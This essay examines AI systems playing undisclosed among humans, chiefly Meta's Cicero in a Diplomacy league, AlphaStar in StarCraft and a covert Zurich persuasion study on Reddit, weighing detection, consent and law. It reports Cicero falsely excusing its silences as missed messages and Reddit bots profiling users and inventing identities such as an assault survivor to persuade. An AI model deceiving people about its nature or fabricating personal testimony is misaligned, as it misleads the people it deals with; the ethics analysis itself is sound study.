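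Announcing a machine also leads to more false accusations. At 50%, a player who accuses an opponent of being a machine will be wrong half the time. Informed players may therefore find more machines simply because they accuse more opponents, as may have happened in the later games with Cicero.

### How StarCraft players found AlphaStar

Players who start with little suspicion can still detect a machine if the clues are strong enough. In July 2019, DeepMind, Google's AI company, entered its program AlphaStar in ordinary online matches of StarCraft II, a video game in which players build bases and command armies in real time. Blizzard, the game's publisher, had announced the trial to players, who could choose whether to take part. It said that AlphaStar would play only a small number of games and that players would not be told exactly when.

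Any given match was therefore very unlikely to involve AlphaStar. Players still picked out three suspicious accounts within weeks, and Gong (2019), in *Where's AlphaStar?*, describes the clues they discussed on Reddit:

- **Names:** Each account had a "barcode" name made up of capital I's and lowercase L's, which look almost the same on screen. Human players use such names too, to hide who they are, so this was weak evidence.
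- **Greetings:** The accounts often wrote "gl hf", short for "good luck, have fun". This is a common greeting among players and was probably worth even less.
- **Records:** Two of the accounts had won 53 of 60 matches and the other had won 52 of 60. Many strong players win often, but three accounts with nearly the same record are unusual.
- **Controls:** People usually assign groups of units to keys so that they can command them quickly. Recordings of the suspicious accounts' matches showed no such groups.

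One Reddit user thought the groups were missing because AlphaStar sent its commands to the game through software instead of a keyboard and mouse. Gong cautions that nobody knew whether this was a reliable test.

Scientific American's *AI Beats Top Human Players at Strategy Game StarCraft II* reports that players correctly identified three accounts that AlphaStar was secretly using. They noticed that the accounts had played exactly the same number of games over a similar period, and in the recordings they saw actions that would be extremely difficult, if not impossible, for a person. DeepMind responded by switching accounts regularly, among other tricks.

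Opponents could not have found the matching records from a single match, because each saw only one account play one game. They had to compare several accounts to notice that the histories looked alike. AI Impacts' *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* notes that some players also posted recordings of matches in which they believed they had faced the program, so others could check them.

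Players who share clues can come to suspect a machine even when machines are rare. If one match in a thousand involves a machine, three independent clues that are each ten times as likely from a machine raise the probability of a machine to about 50%. A group reviewing recordings can find three such clues much more easily than a single player can during a battle.

Cicero's opponents had neither advantage. They could not compare accounts during play because the site hid the usernames, and no announcement had prompted them to look for a machine. The league players' silence therefore resulted in part from both how the organisers and the team set up the games and how Cicero behaved.

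Detection would have mattered less in StarCraft than in Diplomacy, since AlphaStar did not need anyone's help to win. Detection could still have affected the result. Dave Churchill, an AI researcher, told Scientific American that AlphaStar was vulnerable to strategies it had not seen before. An opponent who recognised the program would have had a good reason to try an unusual strategy.

### Timing, language and style of play

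Cicero's developers knew that the timing of its messages in Diplomacy could reveal that it was a machine, so they trained a model on how long people wait before writing to one another. But their data did not include when each turn began or ended, and the model often scheduled messages too close to the deadline for a reply, or even after it.

The team therefore stopped using the predicted waiting times. Cicero instead sent each message after fifteen seconds, or later if it needed more time to plan and write. An opponent who timed the replies might have noticed that even a simple "yes" took at least fifteen seconds, but a person holding six conversations at once is unlikely to time them. Pluribus's unusual speed would have been easier to notice, because everyone at a poker table waits for the same player to act.

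Cicero's silences before a betrayal had a mechanical cause and could also have looked mechanical, but it often excused them by claiming to have missed a message. Markus Zijlstra tells Dharna and colleagues that Cicero presumably learned this excuse from human games, where people often give it after a silence.

A more obvious problem was that the language model tended to produce made-up details about a personal life, other games and trouble with the website, because people in the training data often chatted about these things. To reduce this, the team blocked about a hundred words and phrases, including "timezone", "previous game" and "internet". It also blocked common names and most insults.

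These filters removed some clues that Cicero was a machine but created another. If a player had asked which timezone Cicero was in, it could not have used the word "timezone" in its answer. However, a Diplomacy player has less reason to press such a question than a Turing test judge does.

Zijlstra's stories about Diplodocus suggest that even very strange play may not look like a machine's. Germany normally relies on armies, but Diplodocus built mainly fleets early on and left its border with France weak. Most French players could have attacked but didn't, because they thought a Germany with so many fleets was no threat to them. They noticed the unusual play but took it as a sign of Germany's plans, not of who was playing Germany. In another game, Diplodocus abandoned all of England's home territory, recaptured some of it later and finished in a very strong position.

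People can also learn a machine's style, which makes that style less useful for telling whether an opponent is a machine. When he is under attack, Zijlstra now fights harder for easily defended areas such as Scandinavia, as Diplodocus did, instead of giving priority to his home centres. Libratus, the two-player poker program that beat professionals in 2017, sometimes bet around $10,000 when there was only $100 or so to win. Noam Brown says that such oversized bets have since become much more popular in high-stakes games.

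### Newer language models

Cicero's language model is no guide to what people would notice about a present-day system. It had 2.7 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers a model learns in training, which was small even in 2022. Its developers had to throw away more than half of what it wrote. More recent evidence comes mainly from Turing tests:

| Test | Machine | What people knew | Who noticed the machine |
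|---|---|---|---|
| Cicero's league, 2022 | Cicero | At most, that the site took part in AI research | One person voiced a suspicion, but nobody asked |
| Human or Not, 2023 | Language models | The stranger might be a bot | 60% of guesses about bots were correct |
| Jones and Bergen, 2025 | GPT-4.5, told to write like a young introvert | One of two partners was a machine | 27% of judgements were correct |
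| Temtsin and colleagues, 2025 | GPT-4 Turbo | One of two partners was a machine | All but one participant |

The judges who faced GPT-4.5 knew that one of their two partners was a machine, so a lack of suspicion cannot explain their mistakes. They did worse than random guessing, which would have been right about half the time, because the clues they relied on pointed towards the wrong partner.

Instructing the models to adopt a persona helped them pass as human. Cameron Jones, who ran the study with Benjamin Bergen, says in UC San Diego's *AI can seem more human than real humans* that it is "relatively easy to prompt these models to be indistinguishable from humans". Nearly everyone caught GPT-4 Turbo, but it was an older model and its judges had no time limit. ChatGPT 5.2's later pass in Finnish suggests that models can also pass in languages other than English.

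A high pass rate in a five-minute test doesn't guarantee that a model would go unnoticed through a whole game of Diplomacy. The model has to negotiate for hours and stay consistent about its plans and promises, which gives it more chances to make a mistake than small talk does.

Social deduction games such as Mafia and Werewolf would be a more demanding test if people played them with a current model. The players already examine each other's words for signs of pretence, and anyone who becomes suspicious has a reason to say so, because the group votes on whom to expel. Researchers would see many suspicions that Diplomacy players might keep to themselves. But they would have to ask players whether they suspected someone of being a machine or of being in the mafia, since a vote to expel could mean either. The Mafia studies described earlier can't show how often people notice a machine, because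 only programs played.

People have also become more alert to machines since 2022. Jones advises them to be "much less confident" that a stranger online is human. Players who follow this advice will start a game more suspicious than Cicero's opponents did, even if nobody tells them anything about that game. Suppose a machine with better language is only twice as likely as a person to send a strange message, but players now start with a 10% suspicion instead of 1%. One strange message would raise their suspicion to 18%, compared with 5% in the earlier example. A program that writes better than Cicero could therefore face more suspicion than Cicero did, and so could a person who phrases a message badly.

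## Consent, debriefing and the objections to concealment

Nobody asked Cicero's opponents beforehand whether they were willing to play against a machine. The team asked for consent only after the last game, and only to publish the players' exchanges with Cicero. By the usual standards for research that deceives people, the league does well on risk, fairly well on debriefing and badly on prior consent.

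### What the players heard, and when

In November 2021, nine months before Cicero's first league game, the owner of webDiplomacy told users that outside groups were developing programs to play Diplomacy (kestasjk, 2021, *Codazen & FAIR 3rd party dev work*). The owner added that FAIR, Meta's research group, was paying a firm called Codazen to modernise the site, and that users could find the existing bots on a page for creating bot games. The post did not mention bots in ordinary games.

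Accounts of the site's standing notice differ. Bakhtin and colleagues mention only the general notice about AI research and game modes with bots. A commentary, *FAIR made an agent capable of playing Diplomacy well at blitz speed* (2022), claims that the terms of service warned users they might be playing with an automated agent. The team's description is probably more reliable, because they had every reason to mention a stronger warning if there was one.

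Bakhtin and colleagues told players nothing about their own games until the research was over. They then told all the players about Cicero, asked who was willing to have their exchanges published, and offered ways to contact the authors directly. They took this procedure from an earlier study of persuasive chatbots. It is unclear how many players agreed to publication. The sample conversations in the article come from test games with its own authors.

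No published account of the league appears to report a review by an ethics board. The supplement's ethics section covers privacy, toxic language, manipulation and disclosure, but not ethics board review. Meta may have reviewed the plan internally without saying so.

### The usual conditions for deceiving participants

The main US rules for research on people are in a federal policy known as the Common Rule. It applies to research that federal agencies conduct or fund, and many universities apply it to all their studies. Meta's privately funded Cicero project was probably outside it, although several of the researchers also worked or studied at universities whose own policies may have required a review. The Common Rule is still a useful standard because it sets out what a review board would have looked for.

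A board can let researchers leave things out of the consent process, or skip consent altogether, if the study meets these conditions:

- The study involves no more than minimal risk, meaning no more than people meet in daily life or in routine tests.
- The researchers could not practicably do the study otherwise.
- The omission does not harm participants' rights and welfare.
- Where appropriate, the researchers tell participants the relevant facts afterwards.

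A further condition concerns identifiable private information, which researchers may use only if the study could not practicably be done without it.

The Common Rule also sets lighter requirements for brief, harmless experiments on adults, and playing an online game is one of its examples. But an experiment that deceives people about its nature or purpose qualifies only if they agree in advance to take part knowing that the researchers will keep something from them or mislead them. The researchers do not have to tell them what the deception is.

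The ethics code of the American Psychological Association sets similar conditions. Psychologists may deceive participants only if the study has significant value and no effective alternative is feasible. They may not deceive participants about anything likely to cause physical pain or severe emotional distress. They must explain the deception as early as they can, preferably when a participant finishes and at the latest when data collection ends. Participants may then withdraw their data.

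Experimental economists are stricter, with a strong norm against deceiving participants at all, and some of their journals reject studies that do. The reason is mainly practical. An experiment with money works only if participants believe what the experimenter tells them about the payoffs and the other players. If one laboratory lies, people who hear about it may also distrust other researchers' experiments.

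Most economists distinguish between saying something false and leaving something out, and object mainly to the first. By that standard, Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues plainly deceived the half of their participants whom they told the opposite of the truth about their partner. The Cicero team's conduct is harder to classify, because the team relied on players assuming that all their opponents were human but is not known to have told them so.

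### Applying the conditions to the league

The players were at little risk. They were playing a board game for supply centres, under hidden usernames, against an opponent whose messages were almost entirely about the game. The site also removed personal details, such as real names and addresses, from players' messages before they reached Cicero.

Cicero could still have insulted someone, because the team found that filtering its language stopped most bad behaviour but not all. The filter for offensive and rude language caught only four of 1,330 unfiltered drafts sampled from situations in the first fifteen league games, so the model seldom wrote such things. A subtler problem was that Cicero tended to call other players "he". Masculine pronouns made up 75% of the relevant pronouns in its training messages and feminine ones 1%, and Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that the habit could lead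 it to misgender people. Neither problem is worse than what players meet in ordinary online games.

One defence of concealment is that there was no workable alternative, since the team expected players who knew about the machine to treat it differently. That is a good reason not to reveal which player it was, but a weaker reason for not asking people in advance whether they would join a league in which some games might include a machine. Diplodocus's developers had announced a bot in each game, so a more open design was clearly feasible. Its likely drawback was that some players would hunt for the program, as in the team's earlier silent games. Whether that drawback was serious enough to justify concealment is a matter of judgement, and ethics boards exist partly so that researchers do not make such judgements alone.

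**Debriefing.** The team told everyone about Cicero afterwards, which many covert tests would not have done, but at about the latest time that the psychologists' code permits. The games ran from 19 August to 13 October, so anyone who played only on the first day waited almost eight weeks or longer to find out. Telling each person after their last game would have been better for them, but a single player who told others could have ruined the rest of the test. The 37 people who played with Cicero only once therefore had to wait in order to protect games they were not in.

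**Withdrawing data.** The team asked players for permission to publish their conversations, which is narrower than letting them withdraw their data from the study. The published scores cover all 240 human seats, so either no player asked to have their results removed or the team did not offer that option.

Letting players withdraw all their data would have been awkward. Cicero's score in a game depends on everyone else's, so removing one person would mean discarding a game that five other people had played. Players who lost badly might also have been more likely to withdraw, which would have biased the average. The team could still have let people delete their messages and their row in the table of scores, since neither affects Cicero's average of 25.8%.

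The league does not qualify for the Common Rule's lighter track, which requires participants to agree beforehand to be misled. A notice that a site takes part in AI research is not such an agreement. A board might still have approved the league under the general waiver because the risk was so low, but it would have had to decide that asking players first was impracticable.

### A general notice and a particular game

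The most direct objection to the league is that knowing a site hosts AI research is different from agreeing to play a particular game with a machine. Consent normally requires that people know roughly what will happen to them and can refuse. A player who did not want to play machines could refuse only by leaving the league, and had no particular reason to think leaving was necessary.

The site's separate page for bot games made this worse. The more visible that page was, the more confident players would have been that their opponent in an ordinary game was human. A notice about declared bots may therefore have misled players more than no notice at all.

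A defender of the team could reply that people accept many undisclosed conditions online. Websites constantly test layouts and prices on visitors without asking, and few visitors object to any single test. If asking for specific consent would have ruined a harmless study, a general warning and a full explanation afterwards may be the best anyone can do.

This reply is reasonable for tests that do not change what people believe they are doing, but weaker for the league, where players were deciding whom to trust. Blizzard let StarCraft players choose whether to join the AlphaStar trial, which showed that testers can ask first without revealing which matches include the program. Asking may make concealment harder, since some players then found AlphaStar's accounts.

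### Lost time and a lost tournament place

The forty games took about 72 hours in all, with six people in each game. Cicero's 82 opponents therefore gave the research about 432 hours of play, an average of just over five hours each. The two people who played against Cicero eleven times gave about twenty hours each.

Wongkamjan and colleagues later paid people at least $70 to play a game of about three hours with Cicero. At that rate, the league's 432 hours would have cost about $10,000. If its players were unpaid, they unknowingly gave Meta something of value, though only about $120 per person.

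Some players also probably placed lower because of Cicero, which won the tournament within the league. Removing it from the standings would move the runner-up to first and Claes de Graaff from fifth to fourth, although a person in Cicero's seat would have taken centres from different players, so the other results might have changed too. Still, people competed for a title that an undeclared machine could win. It is unclear whether the organisers revised the standings or whether the games changed anyone's rating on the site.

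Cicero's opponents had not agreed to play a machine, so they had a fair complaint even though a strong human stranger would have hurt their scores just as much. A runner beaten by a hidden motorcycle has a similar complaint, even if a faster runner would have recorded the same time. Tournament players accept the risk of losing to anyone entitled to enter. If the rules allowed machines, the players should have known that, and if the rules did not, Cicero should not have taken first place. The organisers could have fixed this easily by leaving Cicero out of the final ranking.

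A member of the research team seems to have helped organise the event. In the Reddit session, MetaAI_Official wrote that Meta had joined a league designed by members of the Diplomacy community, but also that "Markus was instrumental in organising this", apparently meaning Markus Zijlstra, one of Cicero's authors. He was familiar to players, and NADF, a Diplomacy website, says he produced a YouTube series about the game under the name Captain Meme.

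His role as organiser gave him a conflict of interest, because he knew that one entrant was a machine and had a stake in how well it did. Players may also have joined because they knew and trusted him. But he understood the community better than an outside researcher would have, and his colleague credited him with "care for the people involved". If the games were played because of his work, some players might not have had a league to enter without the research.

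One opponent in that session also recalled that some of the better players had been "involved in the playtesting and design side". This could mean the design of the league or of Cicero. If it means Cicero, a few players may have known more than the others, and the concealment would have been less complete than the paper suggests.

### Lies about moves and lies about the player

Everyone who sits down to play Diplomacy knows that players lie to each other. Those who object to concealing a machine player argue that this permission to lie has limits. By joining a game, a player accepts that France may promise to leave Burgundy alone and then attack it, but does not accept every deception that could affect the game. For example, a person who secretly controlled both France and Germany would be cheating, although the player of either country may lie freely.

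The rules also permit only the players to deceive, and only in order to win. The researchers concealed the machine to get a measurement, not to gain supply centres. The rules of a board game cannot authorise concealment for that purpose, any more than a boxer's consent to be punched by an opponent lets a doctor experiment on the boxer between rounds.

The best answer to this objection is that the games were anonymous. Someone who joins an anonymous game accepts not knowing whether the player of Turkey is a champion, a beginner or an old enemy. Whether Turkey is a program might be one more unknown of that kind. But players would have had only human opponents in mind, and players' behaviour in the earlier games of silent Diplomacy suggests that many would have thought it important that an opponent was a machine.

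Cicero based its messages on its real plans, so it may have lied about its moves less than many of its opponents did. But it lied about itself when it gave the excuse that it had not seen a message in time. Although it did not explicitly claim to be human, the excuse encouraged the recipient to picture a busy person.

### The messages that trained Cicero

Consent was at issue for the people whose messages were used to train Cicero, as well as for the league's players. Cicero learned to write from 12,901,662 messages in 40,408 games on webDiplomacy. Players had sent nearly all of these messages to one other player at a time. They could expect that player, and perhaps the site's moderators, to read them, but they could hardly have expected a company to train a program on them that would write such messages itself.

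To protect players' privacy, webDiplomacy removed the identities of the accounts and automatically redacted personal details before Meta received the data. Bakhtin and colleagues promised not to release the messages, which only they could use, for this research alone. Partly because outsiders can sometimes extract passages from a language model's training data, they also stopped Cicero from producing the markers that replaced redacted details.

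To check the redaction, people redacted 100 games by hand, and the automated method caught everything they had found. This is reassuring, but if the 100 games were a random sample, the result is still consistent with failures in up to about 3% of all games, or some 1,200 of the 40,408. The check is even weaker evidence if the developers adjusted the method until it passed on those games.

Redaction also addresses only part of the objection. It protects people from exposure, but someone can object to the use of a private conversation even if nobody will ever connect it with them. One can reply that the harm is slight, and that finding and asking everyone who had sent messages over many years would have been impracticable. Both points count under the Common Rule, which treats research on data without identities much more leniently than research that deceives living participants. On balance,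 this objection is weaker than the one about the league, where the team could have asked a few dozen people who were about to play.

In December 2023, after the study, kestasjk wrote in the forum thread *Bot Talk* that webDiplomacy was running a scaled-down version of Cicero in a few games at a time. A program trained on the site's old private messages was therefore writing to its current users.

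### What players and the site thought

The recorded reactions are mostly friendly, but few are about being deceived. Users who replied to the 2021 announcement called it "huge", "great news" and "fantastic news", and one had enjoyed playing the existing bots. They were welcoming a better website and openly identified bots, months before an undisclosed bot played in a league. In December 2022, a newcomer wrote in the same thread that they had come to the game because of press reports on Meta's research.

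The league's players have said little on record. The team's account, MetaAI_Official, relayed personal feedback that it had been "a really fun event", but this is second-hand. De Graaff expressed astonishment rather than anger in the remark that reporters printed. The opponent who claimed two wins over Cicero wrote about the result and the standard of play, and did not complain. Nobody appears to have surveyed the 82 people on whether they minded, though the team could easily have asked when it wrote to them for consent.

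Players' approval afterwards would not have settled whether the concealment was justified, because people may forgive a deception that turned out to be harmless and made them part of a famous result, yet still have preferred to be asked. Their approval would be evidence about harm, though, and the lack of public complaints suggests that few players felt seriously wronged.

According to kestasjk's post, anyone who wanted to try Cicero on the site in 2023 could write to the owner for a link, so these players knew they faced a machine and had chosen to. Many users seem to like playing against bots. One in the thread had played 511 games against the site's bots, and another preferred bots because an erratic work schedule made it hard to commit to games with people. Their enthusiasm is a good reason to think that plenty of users would have volunteered for a test that included a machine.

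### The experiment on r/changemyview

A covert test on Reddit shows how much worse such tests can be. For several months, researchers from the University of Zurich posted comments written by language models on r/changemyview, a forum with 3.8 million members where people post an opinion and invite others to argue them out of it. The researchers wanted to see whether the comments would change people's minds. The forum's moderators revealed the study in April 2025 and described it as "psychological manipulation", according to Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments*.

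The researchers used thirteen accounts. They gave the models the text of a post and its author's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation, as guessed by another language model from the author's earlier posts. The models could then tailor comments to people who did not know they had been profiled.

The bots also pretended to be people with relevant experience, posing as a survivor of sexual assault, a trauma counsellor specialising in abuse, and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The programmer Simon Willison points to another comment, in which a bot invented about half a dozen people to win an argument. The comment described how a woman's relatives had come to the United States and which of them had done so legally.

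The forum banned bots and required anyone posting AI-generated comments to disclose it. The researchers admitted breaking these rules and apologised. They argued that disclosure would have defeated the purpose of the study, which was to test how persuasive AI-generated comments are to readers who don't know that AI wrote them. They also called the study low-risk and said its benefits substantially outweighed its risks, because malicious actors could already use the same methods to manipulate elections or incite hatred.

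The Cicero team also made the argument from realism, and it is equally strong in both cases. If it were enough on its own, it would justify almost any hidden experiment, since people nearly always behave more naturally when they don't know they are being studied. The argument from misuse is a good reason to study AI persuasion, but a poor reason to study it on people who came to the forum for honest conversation. Some of them may have confided in or deferred to an invented trauma survivor.

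The moderators said the study was unnecessary and pointed out that OpenAI had tested persuasion with data from the same forum "without experimenting on non-consenting human subjects". Such a test cannot fully replace a live one, because people may react differently when they know they are judging arguments for a study. But it shows that researchers could have learned a good deal about persuasion without deceiving anyone.

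The study underwent a formal ethics review, but nobody has reported one for Cicero's league. The researchers maintained that a university committee had approved the work. A university spokesperson told Engadget that the committee had advised them to comply fully with the platform's rules, but that its recommendations were not legally binding. Formal review therefore does not guarantee an ethical study, particularly if researchers can ignore the advice.

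By 29 April 2025, the researchers had decided not to publish their results, and the university was investigating. Its ethics committee planned stricter reviews, including coordination with online communities before experiments begin. Reddit had banned the accounts. Its chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the study "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and said the company was preparing formal legal demands.

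### Which differences from the league matter

| | Cicero's league | r/changemyview |
|---|---|---|
| The host's position | webDiplomacy gave Cicero access to the site | The forum banned bots and undisclosed AI comments |
| What the machine tried to influence | Moves in a board game | People's real opinions |
| Personal information | The site redacted it before Cicero read a message | A language model inferred it from people's old posts |
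| Claims about the writer | Filters blocked many references to a personal life | Bots invented traumas, jobs and relatives |
| Who revealed the test | The research team, to every player | The forum's moderators |

The most important difference is what the machine tried to influence. A Diplomacy player whom Cicero misled lost a province, and the loss ended with the game. Someone who changed their mind about abuse or race because of an invented witness may still believe the story, repeat it to others and vote according to the new opinion.

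The invented identities make this worse because a personal story is evidence. A sound argument stays sound whoever wrote it, so concealing that a machine wrote it does limited damage. But a survivor's account supports a conclusion only if it is true. A reader persuaded by an invented survivor has relied on false evidence, and learning later that a machine wrote the account removes their reason for changing their mind.

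Using people's posting histories raises a separate objection, because someone who would not mind having unknowingly faced a program might reasonably resent one that used personal information about them. The Reddit bots could tailor their approach to a person's ethnicity or politics, whereas Cicero had no record of its opponents beyond the countries they played, such as France or Turkey.

The Zurich researchers broke a community's rules, overriding its explicit decision about how its members should deal with each other. The Cicero team did not do this, and webDiplomacy's cooperation made the league more legitimate. But that cooperation could not replace the players' missing consent, because the owner of a website cannot consent on behalf of its users, particularly when the company running the test is also paying for improvements to the site.

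Diplomacy players expect deception and members of r/changemyview do not, but this difference is smaller than it looks, because players expect lies about moves, not about whether an opponent is human. Both groups expected to be dealing with people. In both cases the researchers were at fault for using that expectation without asking, though the league was much less harmful.

### The law on telling people that they face a machine

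Laws on disclosure mostly came after these debates began. The Cicero team cited an early one, a 2018 California law that forbids misleading people about a bot's artificial identity in order to deceive them into a purchase or influence their vote. Cicero was not used for either purpose in the league, so the law would not have applied there.

The European Union's AI Act is much broader. Under Article 50, providers must design AI systems meant to interact directly with people so that those people learn they are dealing with an AI system. Providers are exempt if this would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person in the circumstances. People must get the information clearly and no later than their first interaction, so a general notice elsewhere on a website would probably not be enough. Companies that break the rule can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of their worldwide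 annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The duty has applied since 2 August 2026, long after Cicero's games and the Reddit experiment, so neither could have broken it. A similar test today that included a player in the Netherlands, where de Graaff lives, would raise the question of whether the Act's research exclusions apply.

One exclusion covers systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. There is a good case that it covers a program like Cicero, built for a study and used only in it. The case would be weaker if its makers were also preparing a product. The exclusion is harder to apply to the language models behind the Reddit comments, because a general-purpose model has many uses. But one could argue that the researchers built a separate system around the model solely for their study.

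Another exclusion covers research, testing and development before a system goes on the market or into service, but not testing in real-world conditions. A company that tried out a commercial negotiating agent on unsuspecting suppliers would therefore have trouble relying on either exclusion. EU data protection law applies even where an exclusion does, and it places special limits on processing data that reveal a person's ethnic origin or political opinions. A European version of the Reddit study would have to comply with those limits whether or not it had to disclose its bots.

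## Test designs that conceal less

Before Cicero's league, Meta's researchers had tested three other Diplomacy programs on people, in some cases telling them much more. DeepMind and Anthropic have used other designs in other games. Each design leaves a different bias in the result:

| Design | What people know | Main bias that remains |
|---|---|---|
| SearchBot's games on webDiplomacy, 2020 | No specific notice on record | Little from the machine label, if players were unaware |
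| Invited two-player matches, 2021 | Their opponent is a machine | Little, because no third player can take sides |
| Diplodocus tournament, 2022 | One of their six opponents is a machine | Players hunt for the machine |
| AlphaStar's online matches, 2019 | Some match may be against the machine | Volunteers may differ from other players |
| Simulated opponents | No people take part | Programs may not react as people would |
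| Disclosure at random | A machine may play, and the organisers announce it in some games | Players who hear no announcement may still suspect one |

### SearchBot's anonymous games

In 2020, Gray and colleagues entered SearchBot in 116 games of silent Diplomacy on webDiplomacy. Its average score was 26.6%, with a standard error of 3.2 points, while an equal share would have been 14.3%. It ranked 17th of the site's 901 players of silent Diplomacy under a rating system that adjusts for the strength of opponents.

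The appendix on the set-up covers turn lengths, computing time and draws, but not what users were told about the program. SearchBot played under several accounts, and the researchers merged the accounts' records to calculate its rating. A suspicious opponent who looked up one account would have seen only part of its history. Most opponents therefore probably did not know they were playing a program, which makes these games the best baseline for the more open designs.

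But the SearchBot games were less tightly controlled than Cicero's league. Players usually had 24 hours per turn, and a game commonly took one or two months. The researchers fixed bugs and improved the program during the three months of testing, so 26.6% is an average over several versions of SearchBot. Most of the games used draw-size scoring; under the sum-of-squares rule, SearchBot would have averaged 30.9%.

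Gray and colleagues also tested SearchBot with full disclosure, in the games where two leading players each faced six copies of it. The experts averaged 5.7% over 35 games. They scored in the five games they played as France and in none of the other thirty. Against six copies of an older program, DipNet, they had averaged 39.1%.

The two experts played 35 games between them, so they could easily have missed a weakness. The researchers also trained a program to beat a simplified imitation of SearchBot, and it scored at least 42% against six copies of the imitation. They think SearchBot is harder to exploit than the imitation, but it was not practical to train a program against SearchBot directly.

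### Openly invited matches

Telling players everything does the least harm to a test when the game has only two sides. *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021) reports matches between its program, DORA, and invited top players of a two-player version of Diplomacy, France against Austria. The players could have as many practice games as they liked before the matches that counted. DORA still scored 87% over 26 games, or 78% after a correction for luck. It won all thirteen games as Austria and scored 73% as France, which is considered much harder to play.

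As in the poker matches with Pluribus, a player who disliked the idea of losing to a machine could respond only by playing well. The practice games also made the test more demanding than a blind one, because the players could look for DORA's habits before anything was at stake.

DORA was clearly stronger than the people it met, but those games did not show how easily it could be beaten by an opponent that had learned exactly how it played. The researchers trained another program specifically to beat DORA, and it won 90.5% of its games. It still won 85.8% when DORA searched for additional moves during play.

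This format is a good way to test a program's tactics, but it cannot replace Cicero's league. With only two of the seven powers in play, neither player has an ally to win over.

### The Diplodocus tournament

Silent Diplomacy with all seven powers is a harder case, since players can still help or gang up on each other through their moves. In 2022, Diplodocus's developers ran a tournament of 200 such games, each with six people and one program. Players were anonymous, and the developers told them that every game included a program but not which player it was.

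*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* reports games with 62 people, from beginners to experts, recruited from Diplomacy mailing lists and webDiplomacy. Four programs played fifty games each. Two versions of Diplodocus scored an average of 27% and 26%. BRBot, a program trained to exploit typical human moves, averaged 23%, and a seven-player version of DORA averaged 13%. The standard errors were three or four points, so the games do not clearly separate Diplodocus from BRBot or from the best human players, one of whom averaged 25% over thirteen games and another 22% over 57.

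In one respect this was a better design than Cicero's league, where a fixed end date made last-turn betrayals safe. In the Diplodocus tournament, each game had a 20% chance of ending in each year from 1909 to 1912 and a 40% chance from 1913. The players knew these odds but not the actual end date. (In practice, the contractor who ran the tournament ended many of the first 80 or so games too early.)

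Both versions of Diplodocus scored about as well as Cicero did in its league, even though their opponents knew a machine was playing. This doesn't mean disclosure had no effect, because Diplodocus might have scored more without the announcement, and a program is harder to pick out when nobody can talk.

### What happens when players hunt for the machine

Telling players that one of them is a machine invites the others to work out which one. The silent Diplomacy players who tried to identify the program were probably in the Diplodocus tournament. Brown and colleagues cite the paper on the two-player matches as the source for this behavior, but players in those matches had only one opponent, so they had no need to work out which player was the machine.

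How much a hunt distorts the score depends on how well the hunters can identify the machine. Suppose each of the six people picks one opponent as the likely machine and attacks it. If they are guessing, each has a one-in-six chance of picking the machine, so it can expect one attack. Each person can expect five-sixths of an attack, because only the other five people can attack them. The machine is then only slightly worse off than the people, and the hunt mainly adds noise to the results.

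Now suppose each hunter is right half the time. On average, the machine receives three attacks and each person receives only half of one. The machine's score then depends heavily on how well it blends in, which the tester did not want to measure.

Hunters who guess wrong attack a person instead, so someone who plays oddly can lose territory for resembling a machine. Such mistakes probably happened in the tournament, since players often could not identify the program, but nobody has reported how many. The organisers paid players by the hour to discourage collusion, but this may also have encouraged hunting, because a failed attack cost the hunter no money.

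Hunting can also bias a comparison between programs, even if players hear the same announcement in every game. After the tournament, three Diplomacy experts each reviewed seven games by each program without knowing which program was which. One of them described DORA and BRBot as "very non-human". If the players had the same impression, they may have found these two programs more easily and attacked them more. But the reviewers gave simpler explanations for DORA's low score, such as its habit of attacking too many neighbours at once.

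Blind reviews like these are easy to add to a tournament and conceal nothing from the players. They cannot replace scores, since one expert called the strength of the second version of Diplodocus "exceptional" and another called it "very weak". But Diplomacy players normally learn how particular people play and use that to decide whom to trust. Anonymous games leave this out, and the developers used the reviews to look at it. All three experts chose a version of Diplodocus as the program they would most like to work with.

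### AlphaStar and consent to a possible machine

The players who opted in to DeepMind's StarCraft II trial knew that they might face AlphaStar in some match, but not in which one.

Asking for such consent reveals little if the machine seldom plays. Suppose a Diplomacy league asked every entrant to accept that a program would play in one game in ten. At the start of a game, the chance that any particular opponent was the machine would be 1 in 60, compared with 1 in 6 in the Diplodocus tournament. A strange message that would raise a player's suspicion from 1 in 6 to 50% in the tournament would raise it from 1 in 60 to only about 8% in the league.

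For Cicero's forty games to be one in ten of all games played, the league would have needed another 360 without it. On a busy site, people might play that many anyway, so the testers would only have to ask for consent and wait longer. If the testers had to pay for the extra games, the design would be expensive.

Asking for consent introduces selection bias, because people who dislike machines can decline. Those who agree may be friendlier to a program than the average user, or more eager to expose it. Testers could check for this bias by comparing the volunteers' ratings and playing habits with those of other users, but that would not reveal differences in attitude.

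Volunteers also know there is an AI to look for, and StarCraft players did track down some of AlphaStar's accounts. In Diplomacy, the organisers can make the AI harder to identify by hiding usernames until the whole test is over.

### Replacing people with programs

Testers avoid the problem of disclosure entirely if no people take part. Before their tournament, Diplodocus's developers ran games among programs, drawing the seven players at random from a pool. All four programs in the tournament went through this test too, so the results offer a rare check on how well simulated opponents predict results against people:

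| Program | Average score among programs | Average score against people |
|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus, "Low" version | 29% | 26% |
| Diplodocus, "High" version | 28% | 27% |
| BRBot | 18% | 23% |
| DORA | 13% | 13% |

The simulated games ranked the programs in nearly the same order as the games against people. This is encouraging, although the comparison covers only four programs. The scores, however, depend on the pool of opponents. SearchBot scored 26.6% against people on webDiplomacy, then averaged only 7% among the same programs, many of them newer and stronger. A tester could use simulated games to choose which program to try on people, but not to predict how well it will do.

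Simulated opponents were much less reliable once the players could talk. Sending more messages raised Cicero's score by 18 points against imitation agents, but only from 14.3% to 15.7% against six copies of itself. With a standard error of 1.2 points, the smaller gain could easily be luck. A team that ran only one of these tests would conclude either that Cicero should write far more or that the number of messages hardly matters, depending on the test.

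Brown and colleagues also tried removing the link between Cicero's messages and its planned orders. This raised Cicero's score against the imitation agents from 32.0% to 35.5%, probably because it also switched off the message filters and let more messages through. But expert players had rated the messages written with the link as clearly better. If the team had tuned Cicero only against the imitation agents, they might have discarded one of its most useful parts.

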